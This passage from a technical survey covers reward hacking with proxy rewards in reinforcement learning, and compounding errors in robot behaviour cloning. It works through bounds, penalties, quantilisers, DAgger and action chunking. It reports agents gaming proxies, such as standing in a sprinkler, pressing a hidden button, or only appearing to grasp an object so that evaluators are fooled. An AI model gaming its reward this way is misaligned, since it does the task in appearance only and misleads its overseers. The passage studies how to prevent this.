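A perfectly good proxy can also fail the correlation definition, because that definition compares rewards moment by moment. In the toy kitchen where the robot can't take clean dishes out again, a reward of 1 point per act of tidying ranks every policy exactly as the household does. But tidying loses the household a point immediately and benefits it only later. If the base policy chooses between tidying and waiting with equal probability, the two rewards have a correlation of −0.89 (our calculation), so the tidying score wouldn't count as a proxy under this definition.

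### A bound and a penalty

The correlation gives a lower limit on how well a new policy does by the true reward. The limit depends on how far its visit shares differ from the base policy's, measured by the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\mu_\pi \Vert \mu_{\pi_0}) = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\bigl(\mu_\pi(s,a) - \mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)\bigr)^2}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}.$$

Dividing by the base policy's share makes it expensive to do often what the base policy does rarely. Theorem 5.1 of *Correlated Proxies* states that

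$$\frac{J_R(\pi) - J_R(\pi_0)}{\sigma_R} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_P(\pi) - J_P(\pi_0)}{\sigma_P} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\pi_0})}\right),$$

provided that the new policy never does anything the base policy never does.

To prove this, we rescale both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, then subtract $r$ times the true reward from the proxy. The remainder is the part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain, and it has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the base policy. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy can raise the remainder's mean by at most its standard deviation under the base policy times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any further gain in proxy return must come from the true reward.

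In the house with mice, a robot that wipes all day has a divergence of 1.04, and the bound guarantees a true gain of at least 0.24. The actual gain is 0.52. A robot that sweeps all day has a divergence of 99, and the bound allows a loss of up to 1.62, close to the actual loss of 1.48.

Despite the factor $1/r$, a worse proxy lowers the best guarantee the bound can give for a given $\chi^2$. A lemma in the paper caps the right-hand side at $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ times $(1-\sqrt{1-r^2})/r$, and this second factor falls from about 0.63 at $r = 0.9$ to 0.15 at $r = 0.3$. In some environments the bound is not above zero for any policy, even though policies better than the base policy exist. The safe choice is then to keep the base policy.

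Rearranging the bound gives a training objective:

$$\text{maximise}\quad J_P(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\pi_0})}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma_P\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

With the example's $\lambda$ of 0.29, wiping all day scores 0.71, the base policy 0.51, and sweeping all day −0.85. The more familiar KL divergence penalises rare behaviour much less than the chi-squared divergence does. If the base policy swept 0.01% of the time instead of 1%, the KL divergence for sweeping all day would only double, from 4.6 to 9.2, while the chi-squared divergence would rise from 99 to 9,999.

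A robot team will usually have a base policy, but estimating $r$ is much harder because someone has to give true rewards to a sample of moments from that policy's runs. With a sample of 50 moments, there is a 61% chance that none shows sweeping. In that case the team would estimate $r = 1$, because the two rewards agree perfectly on waiting and wiping. It would then set the penalty to zero and get a robot that sweeps all day.

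### Penalising actions or their consequences

Many systems already penalise a policy for departing from a base policy, but they compare the probabilities of actions in each state rather than the visit shares. Action probabilities are easier to compare, and for a chatbot that gives a single reply the two methods are equivalent. For a robot they can differ greatly, because small changes in its actions can add up.

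Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance at each step of pushing through a swing door that it can't reopen. With a discount factor of 0.99, it spends 9% of its discounted time behind the door. If training raises the chance to 1%, the action probabilities change by less than one percentage point, but that share rises to 50%. *Correlated Proxies* proves that almost no penalty on action probabilities can give a general lower bound on the true return.

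The paper tests both penalties in simulation. In one task, a policy doses insulin for patients with diabetes, and the proxy gives too much weight to the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time has action probabilities close to the base policy's, but leaves patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. The only robot in the tests waters tomatoes in a small grid world. Its proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

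| Task | No penalty | Base policy | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on visit shares | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −57.4 | −2.28 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −29.6 | −12.26 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −599 | −72.6 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 2.35 | 5.86 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

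The figures are median true returns over five training runs, using the chi-squared version of both penalties. Without a penalty, every policy ended far below the base policy. Penalising visit shares always beat the base policy, but by very different amounts. It achieved 86% of the possible improvement in insulin dosing and only 11% in pandemic policy, taking the policy trained on the true reward as the best possible. (That isn't quite right for tomato watering, where the penalised policy did better.)

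These results probably overstate how well both penalties would work in practice, since the table reports each one at the strength that gave the highest true return. Choosing that strength requires measuring the true return, and an engineer who could do that easily could train on it instead.

Visit shares are also hard to measure. A second network learns to distinguish the new policy's states and actions from the base policy's, and its confidence is used to estimate the ratio between the shares. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) found that the original method trained this network too little. As a result, policies still spent time in places that the base policy never visited, where the bound offers no protection. Training the network for longer greatly reduced the time spent there.

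### Small errors in rare places

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) point out in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* that a learned reward that is accurate on its training data may still lead to bad behaviour, because optimisation changes which situations the robot gets into. A low average error on recorded behaviour therefore doesn't show that the reward is safe to optimise freely.

In the house with mice, the proxy is wrong only about sweeping, where its error is 3 points. The base policy sweeps 1% of the time, so the average error is 0.03. But optimising the proxy gives a true return of −1, when the best possible is 1. This shortfall of 2 points, known as *regret*, is the largest possible in the example. If the base policy swept 0.01% of the time, the average error would be 0.0003, but the regret would still be 2.

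There is a guarantee if the recordings cover everything. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average error, and suppose that every action in every state takes up at least a share $m$ of the base policy's time. The error for any one action is then at most $\varepsilon/m$, so the true and proxy returns of any policy differ by at most $\varepsilon/m$. The policy that is best by the proxy can lose this amount once through its own score being too high and once through the best policy's score being too low, so its regret is at most

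$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{m}.$$

Here the bound is $2 \times 0.03/0.01 = 6$, which is useless because the regret can't exceed 2. To guarantee a regret below 0.1, the average error would have to be below 0.0005. For a robot with a camera, there is no finite bound, because most possible images never appear in its recordings, which makes $m$ zero.

### Why the true return rises and then falls

Engineers often see the true return improve for a while and then get worse as training on a proxy reward continues. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Karwowski and colleagues explain the pattern geometrically.

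As in Skalse's proof, each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function has a direction in which its return rises fastest. In a finite environment, the possible points fill a shape with flat sides and corners, because visit counts can't be negative. Training roughly follows the proxy's direction, which at first also raises the true return if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path reaches a side of the shape, it turns to follow that side in whichever direction still raises the proxy return, and this may lower the true return.

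Suppose that, in the house without mice, an untrained robot divides its time equally between waiting, wiping and sweeping. The proxy return rises fastest if the robot replaces waiting with sweeping and leaves wiping unchanged. Once the robot no longer waits, it can raise the proxy return further only by replacing wiping with sweeping.

| Point in training | Wait | Wipe | Sweep | Proxy return | True return |
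|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Robot stops waiting | 0% | 33% | 67% | 1.67 | 0.73 |
| End | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 0.60 |

The angle between the two rewards is 53°, so the true return rises at first and falls after the turn. In the house with mice, the angle is 120° and the true return falls from the start, even though the two rewards there have a correlation of 0.83 under the base policy. Sweeping counts as much as waiting or wiping in the angle, but it barely affects the correlation because the base policy rarely sweeps. A high correlation is therefore reassuring only if the robot stays close to the base policy.

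Karwowski and colleagues estimated how common the pattern is by generating small environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, and pairing true rewards with proxies at various distances from them. The true return rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. This figure depends on how they generated the rewards and isn't an estimate of the rate for robots.

### When to stop

The same geometry gives a rule for stopping. Suppose the engineer knows that the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most $\theta$. Training produces policies $\pi_0, \pi_1, \pi_2, \dots$, and should stop at the first $\pi_i$ for which

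$$\frac{J_P(\pi_{i+1}) - J_P(\pi_i)}{\lVert \mu_{\pi_{i+1}} - \mu_{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert P\rVert.$$

The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of change in the visit shares. $\lVert P \rVert$ is the length of the proxy reward vector, counting only changes that some policy can bring about. When this rate falls below the threshold, further training would lower at least one possible true reward within the angle $\theta$ of the proxy.

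In the house without mice, the gain per unit of change is $\lVert P\rVert$ on the first stretch and $0.5\lVert P\rVert$ on the second. An engineer who allows for an angle of up to 53° has a threshold of $0.80\lVert P\rVert$ and stops at the turn, where the true return is 0.73. An engineer who thinks the angle is at most 20° has a threshold of $0.34\lVert P\rVert$ and continues until the robot sweeps all day.

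The rule is safe only if $\theta$ is an upper limit on the actual angle. If the actual angle is larger, stopping early may do no better than unrestricted training. If $\theta$ is higher than necessary, or if the gain per unit of change doesn't fall steadily during training, the rule is still safe but may stop at a worse policy than necessary.

In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall in true return but gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. For example, if sweeping were really worth 1.5 points, an engineer who allowed for 53° would stop at a true return of 1.33 and miss the 1.5 available at the end.

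A robotics team would struggle to use the rule directly. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating $\theta$ from expert judgements or from the way the team learned the reward, but small samples miss rare errors here too. The rule also needs visit shares, which are hard to estimate for a robot with cameras and many joints. A more practical approach is to test saved copies of the policy on the real task and stop training when they get worse. No proof supports this approach, but it needs only a measure of task performance that the team trusts.

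### Copying only the best demonstrations

A *quantiliser* limits optimisation by choosing at random from the best fraction $q$ of a base policy's behaviour, as ranked by the proxy. With $q = 1$ it copies the base policy, and as $q$ approaches 0 it picks the base policy's behaviour with the highest proxy score. Jessica Taylor proposed this method in 2016, and Carey (2019) studies it in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*

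A quantiliser takes any given action at most $1/q$ times as often as the base policy does. So if the proxy leaves out harm that averages $k$ under the base policy, and never scores an action below its true value, that harm averages at most $k/q$ under the quantiliser. In the house with mice, $k$ is 0.03.

| Fraction $q$ | Wait | Wipe | Sweep | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
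| 1 | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 98% | 2% | 1.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0% | 90% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | −1.00 |

Even a mild selection gets nearly all the benefit here, because it removes the waiting.

The guarantee assumes that the proxy never underrates any behaviour. If it can, overlooked benefits may cancel overlooked costs in the base policy's average, making $k$ look small. With $q = 0.1$, each point by which the proxy could underrate some behaviour lowers the guaranteed return by 9 points.

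Carey built quantilisers by ranking whole demonstrations by the proxy and training a policy to copy the best ones. In one task, a simulated one-legged robot was meant to hop forward, and the proxy was its average forward lean. A robot trained by reinforcement learning leaned forward and fell over. A quantiliser that copied the top 1% of 3,835 demonstrations did much better than plain imitation of all of them. In the other two tasks, a car on a hill and a pinball game, quantilisers beat reinforcement learning but did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The guarantee applied only to the pinball game.

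This is probably the easiest method for a robotics team to try, since it only involves sorting demonstrations before training. But to rely on its guarantee, the team would need to know that its demonstrators rarely cause harm that the proxy misses, which is plausible for careful operators, and that the proxy errs only by overestimating the true reward, which is rarely possible to establish.

### Training for the worst case

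Liu and colleagues keep the correlation assumption but drop the idea of optimising one fixed proxy. They consider every true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy under the base policy, and look for the policy whose return is highest under the worst of them. The worst reward has a formula, so training doesn't have to search for it. If $\bar P$ is the policy's average proxy reward after rescaling to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, the objective is

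$$r\,\bar P - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi\Vert\mu_{\pi_0}) - \bar P^2}.$$

This resembles the earlier penalty, but it subtracts the part of the divergence that the proxy gain accounts for, which tightens the guarantee. For the robot that wipes all day in the house with mice, the guaranteed gain rises from 0.24 to 0.30.

In tests on the same tasks as *Correlated Proxies*, the new policies had better worst-case returns than the earlier method and remained competitive on the true reward. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled way to choose $r$. They tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case return, which was 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for insulin. A robot team would have the same difficulty choosing $r$, though it could choose a low value and accept a more cautious robot.

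### Repairing the proxy

Engineers can correct the reward as errors appear instead of limiting optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* adds a learned correction $g$ to the hand-written proxy. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on the corrected reward, and a person compares its runs with those of a reference policy. The reference policy can be poor as long as it differs enough from the new policy to expose what the new policy is doing wrong.

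The method assumes that proxies usually go wrong by rewarding something too highly. Where the original proxy already agrees with the person, training keeps $g$ close to zero. Where they disagree, training favours lowering the worse run's score over raising the better one's. The method weakens both pressures over successive rounds in case the assumption is false. On tasks including traffic control and insulin dosing, it needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and it matched or beat the alternatives.

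The comparisons in those experiments came from a formula based on the true reward, not from people. Human evaluators can be fooled, as they were when the robot's hand only appeared to grasp the object. The robot also has to carry out the bad behaviour before anyone can rate it poorly. Otherwise, many robotics teams can meet the requirements, since they have an old controller and someone who can judge videos.

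### Screening each new experience

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) applies a check earlier, before the robot learns from a suspicious reward. The robot first uses experience that contains no hacking to learn what rewards to expect. When a new reward differs noticeably from the prediction, the algorithm trains two copies of the policy for a while, one with the new experience and one without it. It scores both using the robot's existing estimates of reward and future return, and discards the new experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

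If those estimates are always within $\varepsilon$ of the true return, accepting an experience produces a copy whose true return is at most $2\varepsilon$ below the other copy's. This bound applies to each decision separately, so small losses could still add up over thousands of decisions.

The tests covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots. In one task, a robot arm meant to reach a target could instead earn a one-off 50 points by keeping its tip in a small region for 15 frames, which pressed a hidden button. Ordinary training led to hacking, but the screened version performed about as well as training on the true reward in all seven tasks. The screened version took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long on the simulated robots.

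Much of the benefit may come from the initial data. When Opryshko and colleagues removed the check and froze the reward model learned from that data, the policy still matched one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. In the other two, the frozen model contained errors that the policy exploited.

They also tested whether a penalty on visit shares could have solved the grid worlds. For each training run, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both the cautious starting policy and a hacking policy. In one grid world, no strength did so in any run, and in most of the others, a suitable strength existed in only some runs or none. The policy trained on the true reward often differed so much from the starting policy that a penalty strong enough to rule out the hacking policy ruled out both. But the test compared only three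 existing policies, so a penalty might still have led to a useful policy somewhere between them.

A robotics team could collect hack-free experience if hacking requires unusual conditions, as with the hidden button, where random movements were enough to collect it. But if the reward is wrong about ordinary behaviour, the robot will learn the same mistake from the initial data, and the mistake will pass the check. Scoring the two copies also requires running both policies, and all but one of the reported experiments used the exact simulator for this. On a physical robot, the team would need a learned model of the world accurate enough to rank the copies correctly.

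## Why do small copying errors grow when the robot acts?

Behaviour cloning gives a robot no reward to hack, but small copying errors can compound as they lead the robot into situations its demonstrations don't cover. How fast the errors grow depends on whether the robot can recover from a mistake and on how one measures a copying error. With continuous actions such as joint angles, which a network almost never copies exactly, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even if the robot would settle after a disturbance without any correction.

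### Leaving the demonstrated path

Suppose a person demonstrates fifty times how to put a glass on a shelf, and their hand always stays within 1 cm of the same path. A network learns to predict each movement to within a few millimetres. When the robot acts on its own, its first few errors leave the gripper 5 mm too far left. The recordings cover that position, so the next predictions are still accurate. Some steps later, the gripper is 15 mm too far left. No recording shows the view from there, so the network has to extrapolate and its next error is larger. The errors keep growing until the glass hits the edge of the shelf.

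A skilled demonstrator can make this covariate shift more damaging, because they make few mistakes and so seldom show how to recover from one. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, saw this in the video game Super Mario Bros. Their expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The imitator often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration showed how to get away from one.

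### From ε to εT²

In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proved an upper bound on the harm from copying errors. Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each with a penalty between 0 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of steps in the demonstrator's runs at which the policy would choose a different action. The policy's expected total penalty is then at most $T^2\varepsilon$ higher than the demonstrator's.

To derive this, follow the demonstrator through a run and ask at every step what the policy would have done. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a different answer at step $t$, so that the $e_t$ add up to $T\varepsilon$. Until the first different answer, the robot acting alone would have been in exactly the same states. The probability that it has left the demonstrator's path by step $t$ is therefore at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. Once it has left, each step costs at most 1 more than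 the demonstrator's. Adding this up over all steps gives

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{T}\,(e_1 + \dots + e_t) \;\le\; T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon,$$

where $C$ is the expected total cost and $\pi^*$ is the demonstrator's policy.

Take a task of 200 steps and an error rate of 0.001, which would look excellent on held-out demonstrations.

| What happens after an error | Expected number of steps lost |
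|---|---|
| The robot recovers at once | 0.2 |
| The robot recovers after five steps | about 1 |
| The robot never recovers | 18.8 |
| The robot never recovers, and all the errors come at the first step | 40 |

The third figure is $\sum_{t=1}^{200}(1 - 0.999^t)$, since step $t$ is lost if the robot has made an error by then. In the last row, the robot goes wrong immediately on 20% of runs and loses all 200 steps, so the average loss equals the bound of $T^2\varepsilon = 40$. If the task is twice as long, the loss without recovery rises from 18.8 to 70.5 steps, while the loss with immediate recovery only doubles, to 0.4.

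### Asking the expert about the robot's own mistakes

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, that collects data where the robot actually goes:

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the robot run with that policy.
3. Ask the expert which action they would have taken in each state the robot reached.
4. Add these answers to all the earlier data, retrain, and go back to step 2.

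In the early rounds, the expert can control the robot part of the time, so the robot doesn't spend all its time in situations a better policy would never reach.

The cost now grows linearly with $T$, provided that the expert could recover from the robot's mistakes. Let $u$ be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Imagine that the robot acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes the run. Letting the robot act for one step more changes nothing if it picks the expert's action, and costs at most $u$ if it doesn't. Going from a run controlled entirely by the expert to one controlled entirely by the robot takes $T$ such changes, so

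$$C(\pi) - C(\pi^*) \le uT\varepsilon.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states that the *robot* reaches, which are the states DAgger trains on. With $u = 1$, the robot in the table loses at most 0.2 steps. But if the robot can break the glass, $u$ may be as large as $T$ because the expert can't undo the damage, and the bound is $T^2\varepsilon$ again.

DAgger also needs a policy that can fit the expert's answers in all the states it collects. Its guarantee applies to the best policy produced during training, which may not be the last one, and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to $uT$.

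DAgger can take much less human effort in practice. In a racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller to steer a kart around a track floating in space. Training on more laps by the human expert didn't reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. Each round took one lap, or about 1,000 images at five images per second, so 15 rounds took about 50 minutes of human steering.

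A robot arm can break real glasses when it makes mistakes, while a kart that falls off the track is put straight back. It is also awkward for the expert to say how they would move while the robot does something else. Training with a reward after imitation also lets a robot practise in states it reaches itself, but it requires a reward in place of the expert's answers.

### When a longer task does no harm

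Foster, Block and Misra (2024) show in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that plain behaviour cloning can do much better than $T^2\varepsilon$ suggests. They train the policy with the log loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid o)$, and consider the probability $p$ that it differs from the demonstrator at any point in a run. If the total reward of a run lies between 0 and $R$, the robot earns at most $Rp$ less than the demonstrator on average.

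If the demonstrator always acts the same way in the same state, $p$ is the same whether we measure it on the demonstrator's runs or the robot's, because the two runs are identical until the robot first acts differently. Covariate shift therefore does not increase this measure of error.

The length of the task need not increase $p$ either. A simple version of the argument uses a finite list of $N$ deterministic candidate policies, one of which is the demonstrator's. A candidate that would differ on a share $p$ of runs matches all of $n$ demonstrations with probability $(1-p)^n \le e^{-pn}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate that matches all the demonstrations then satisfies

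$$p \le \frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With a million candidates and 200 demonstrations, $p$ is at most 8.4% with 95% confidence, however many steps the task has. A longer task gives the policy more chances to go wrong, but each demonstration also tests it at more steps. Foster and colleagues prove a similar bound for the log loss, with larger constants, that allows candidates that choose actions randomly.

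This is consistent with Ross and Bagnell, who took $\varepsilon$ as given and assumed the worst arrangement of errors. $p$ is about $T\varepsilon$ if the errors fall on separate runs, but it can be as low as $\varepsilon$ if they cluster on the same few runs.

This result requires that the policy class contain the demonstrator's policy and that the same network choose the actions at every step. If the robot earns up to 1 point per step, $R$ equals $T$, so the loss still grows linearly with $T$. A demonstrator who acts partly at random is harder to copy, and the error then falls only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

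Under the same conditions, Foster and colleagues prove that no interactive method, including DAgger, can improve on this for every class of policies. The racing kart result doesn't contradict this proof, because the kart's controller was a linear function of a 25 by 19 pixel image and probably couldn't represent the human's steering exactly.

### Actions that are never exactly right

Joint angles and speeds are continuous, so a robot almost never copies a demonstrator's exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example in which a learner must reproduce an unknown curve from $n$ exact points on it. Its typical error can fall as $1/n$, but the probability that its answer differs from the true value stays at 1.

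That makes the earlier bounds useless. A policy that is always wrong by a hundredth of a degree has $\varepsilon = 1$ and $p = 1$. The first bound then allows a loss of 40,000 steps in a 200-step task, and the second allows the robot to lose the entire reward. An engineer can round the actions to a fixed list, as some robot policies do, but the rounding errors can also compound.

Simchowitz and colleagues therefore measure the average size of the error and get a much worse result. They consider *stable* systems, in which the effect of any small push dies out exponentially, both when nobody controls the system and when the expert does. The expert's policy is smooth and deterministic. The imitator's policy must also be smooth and depend only on the current state, and any random noise it adds must have the same distribution in every state.

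They construct a family of such systems in which every learning method that produces policies of this kind has a large error on at least one system. When the policy acts for $T$ steps on that system, its error is at least a constant times $1.05^T$ times the smallest error achievable on the demonstrations, up to a cap. For 200 steps, $1.05^T$ is about 17,000. The theorem covers any method that learns only from the demonstrations, even if it is also given the true costs.

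| Result | What counts as copying error | Main assumption | Extra cost when acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Share of the demonstrator's steps with a different action, $\varepsilon$ | Each step costs at most 1 | At most $T^2\varepsilon$ |
| Ross and colleagues (DAgger) | Share of the robot's own steps with a different action, $\varepsilon$ | The expert can recover at a cost of at most $u$ | At most $uT\varepsilon$ |
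| Foster and colleagues | Probability of any different action in a run, $p$ | The demonstrator is deterministic | At most $Rp$ |
| Simchowitz and colleagues | Average size of the difference in actions | Smooth policies, unknown dynamics | Can grow exponentially with $T$ |

The results are compatible because they start from different measures of error. For most robots, training can make only the last measure small.

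The exponential result is a worst case, however. When Foster and colleagues tested a simulated two-legged walker with continuous actions, the imitator's performance relative to the total reward available didn't get worse as runs got longer. Some systems tolerate small errors, and the theorem doesn't establish how common it is for errors to grow exponentially.

### Two machines with identical demonstrations

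The proof uses two machines that produce exactly the same recordings but need opposite corrections. Each has a state with two coordinates, $x$ and $y$, and the policy chooses two pushes, $u$ and $v$. With numbers filled in, the next state $(x', y')$ is

$$\text{Machine A:}\quad x' = 1.4x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = -0.6x + 0.2y + v$$

$$\text{Machine B:}\quad x' = -0.9x + 0.6y + u, \qquad y' = 0.2y + v$$

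With no control input, both machines eventually settle at zero. The expert for machine A uses $u = -1.4x - 0.6y$ and $v = 0.6x$. The expert for machine B uses $u = 0.9x - 0.6y$ and $v = 0$. Each expert moves its machine to $x' = 0$ and $y' = 0.2y$.

Suppose that every demonstration starts with $x = 0$. On both machines, $x$ stays at zero, $y$ shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step, and the expert pushes by $u = -0.6y$, so we couldn't tell even from a million recordings which machine produced them.

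The imitator learns the push of $-0.6y$, but it has to guess how to react when $x$ isn't zero. Because its policy is smooth, its reaction to a small $x$ is roughly proportional, so $u \approx ax - 0.6y$ for some number $a$. This gives

$$x' \approx (1.4 + a)\,x \;\text{ on machine A}, \qquad x' \approx (a - 0.9)\,x \;\text{ on machine B}.$$

$x$ shrinks only if $a$ is between −2.4 and −0.4 on machine A, or between −0.1 and 1.9 on machine B. These ranges don't overlap, so no single $a$ works on both machines. The best compromise is $a = -0.25$, which makes $x$ grow by 15% per step on both. At that rate, an error of 1 mm exceeds 1 m after 50 steps.

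On machine A, copying the expert is worse than doing nothing. Left alone, the machine keeps $x$ in check through $y$, because a positive $x$ pushes $y$ down and the lower $y$ then pulls $x$ back. The expert's push of $-0.6y$ cancels that pull, which is safe only because the expert also corrects $x$ directly. The imitator copies the push but not the correction.

In the full construction, a small copying error makes $x$ non-zero. Half the runs start in another region, where the right action follows a complicated curve. The expert moves from there exactly to $x = 0$, but an imitator that has learned the curve slightly wrong lands slightly away from it. The imitator could avoid the later growth by not copying the push of $-0.6y$, but it would then make a large error in the demonstrated states.

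The result depends on the dynamics being unknown, which is common when robots handle objects. An engineer who knew the dynamics could rule out policies that make the machine unstable.

### Looking less often

Most current robot policies use *action chunking*, which means they predict a sequence of actions from one observation and execute several before taking another observation. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) that chunking prevents errors from growing exponentially if the uncontrolled system is stable and the executed chunks are long enough.

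Suppose a robot arm's sideways offset would shrink by 10% per step on its own, but the imitator has learned the wrong reaction and pushes the arm further out by 20% of the offset. The offset then grows by a net 10% per step, which multiplies it by 190 million over 200 steps.

Now let the robot plan $\ell$ pushes from a single look, and suppose that each planned push is 20% smaller than the one before, because the policy acts as if the offset will fade. After one chunk, the offset has changed by a factor of

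$$3 \times 0.9^{\ell} - 2 \times 0.8^{\ell}.$$

The offset is multiplied by 1.10 over a chunk of one action, 1.12 over five, 0.83 over ten and 0.34 over twenty. With chunks of ten, the offset after 200 steps is about 2.5% of its original size. The policy is as inaccurate as before, but it reacts to its own errors less often, and the arm has time to settle between observations.

Zhang and colleagues show that the total deviation is then at most a constant times the copying error, and that this constant doesn't depend on the task's length. The robot gets this protection only if it executes the chunk, not if it predicts ten actions and looks again after the first. In simulations of a difficult tool-hanging task, success rose sharply when the robot executed slightly longer chunks, even though it could observe the full state.

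Many robot arms meet the stability condition because the policy only chooses a target position, and a fast low-level controller moves the arm there and holds it. A policy that balances a humanoid by setting joint torques generally has no such controller to stabilize it. Long chunks also have a practical drawback, since the robot doesn't use new observations during a chunk and so can't react if someone moves the glass.

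### Is it the chunk or the delay?

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) questions part of this explanation by studying *delayed policies*, which choose a new action at every step but base it on an observation from $k$ steps earlier. These policies make as many decisions as ordinary ones, so any benefit can't come from making fewer decisions.

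Under its assumptions about smooth dynamics, the paper proves that an ordinary policy's loss can grow as $2^T$ times the copying error, while chunked and delayed policies both lose at most about $(k+1)^{T/k}$ times that error. For $T = 200$ steps and $k = 10$, this lowers the factor from about $10^{60}$ to about $10^{21}$. Both factors are far too large to predict a success rate, but the result is useful for showing that chunks and delays have the same limit.

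Using old information helps because the robot's earlier states contain less accumulated error. The invented arm shows this too. With a four-step delay, the planned push has shrunk to about 8% of the old offset, less than the 10% that the arm loses by itself, so the offset slowly disappears.

Lazzati and colleagues then compared success rates on simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Libero-90 is a set of 90 tasks, and each of the other rows is a single task from the Robomimic benchmark.

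| Task | New action every step | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Square | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Transport | 3.3% | 12.6% | 7.9% | 12.1% |
| Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay did better than chunks on Libero-90 but clearly worse on Tool Hang. Choosing the delay at random at each step nearly eliminated that gap. The paper's explanation is that a chunked policy learns to predict each action from several earlier moments, which works like combining several policies whose errors partly cancel. On a real Franka arm, with 50 demonstrations and 50 test runs per task, random delays matched or beat chunks on three tasks, while a fixed delay generally did worse.

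Some of the gain comes from handling pauses, not from reducing compounding error. People often pause before they change direction, for example after gripping a drawer handle. A policy can learn when the pause ends if it uses an older image, because the current image alone doesn't show how long it has waited.

These experiments ran at 15 to 20 actions per second. At 50 to 60 per second, delayed policies no longer performed as well as chunks, so executing actions in sequence seems to matter on faster robots. The theory explains why delays can limit compounding error, but the Robomimic results show that this isn't the only reason chunks work.

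### Adding randomness

Simchowitz and colleagues also consider policies whose randomness depends on the state. Suppose that an offset $x$ becomes either $1.1x$ or $-1.1x$ at each step, plus the robot's push, and that the robot doesn't know which. It can toss a coin to decide whether to push by $1.1x$ or $-1.1x$. Half the time this cancels the offset exactly, and the robot stays at zero from then on. After ten steps, the chance that any offset remains is 1 in 1,024, but a remaining offset is over 2,600 times its original size. Randomizing makes failures rarer but more extreme, and the average size of the offset still grows by 10% per step.

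*Diffusion policies*, which start from random numbers and refine them into an action over several passes, can represent this kind of randomness. Engineers usually choose them because people perform the same task in different ways. In simulations of one artificial system like the two machines, a diffusion policy drifted less than ordinary behaviour cloning even though the expert had only one way of acting, and adding chunks reduced the drift further. This evidence is preliminary. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that if the uncontrolled system is unstable, errors can grow exponentially whatever kind of policy the imitator uses.

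### Demonstrating recoveries

An unstable system therefore needs different demonstrations. In the example of the two machines, a single recording with $x$ slightly above zero would be enough to tell them apart, because the expert would push $x$ down on machine A and up on machine B.

Zhang and colleagues obtain such recordings by adding small random pushes to the expert's actions in some demonstrations. The robot executes the action plus the push, but the dataset records only the expert's intended action, so the network learns how the expert corrects a disturbance without learning to copy the disturbance. Other demonstrations must have no pushes, because pushes can shift the average path, and a policy trained only on shifted paths would learn the wrong one.

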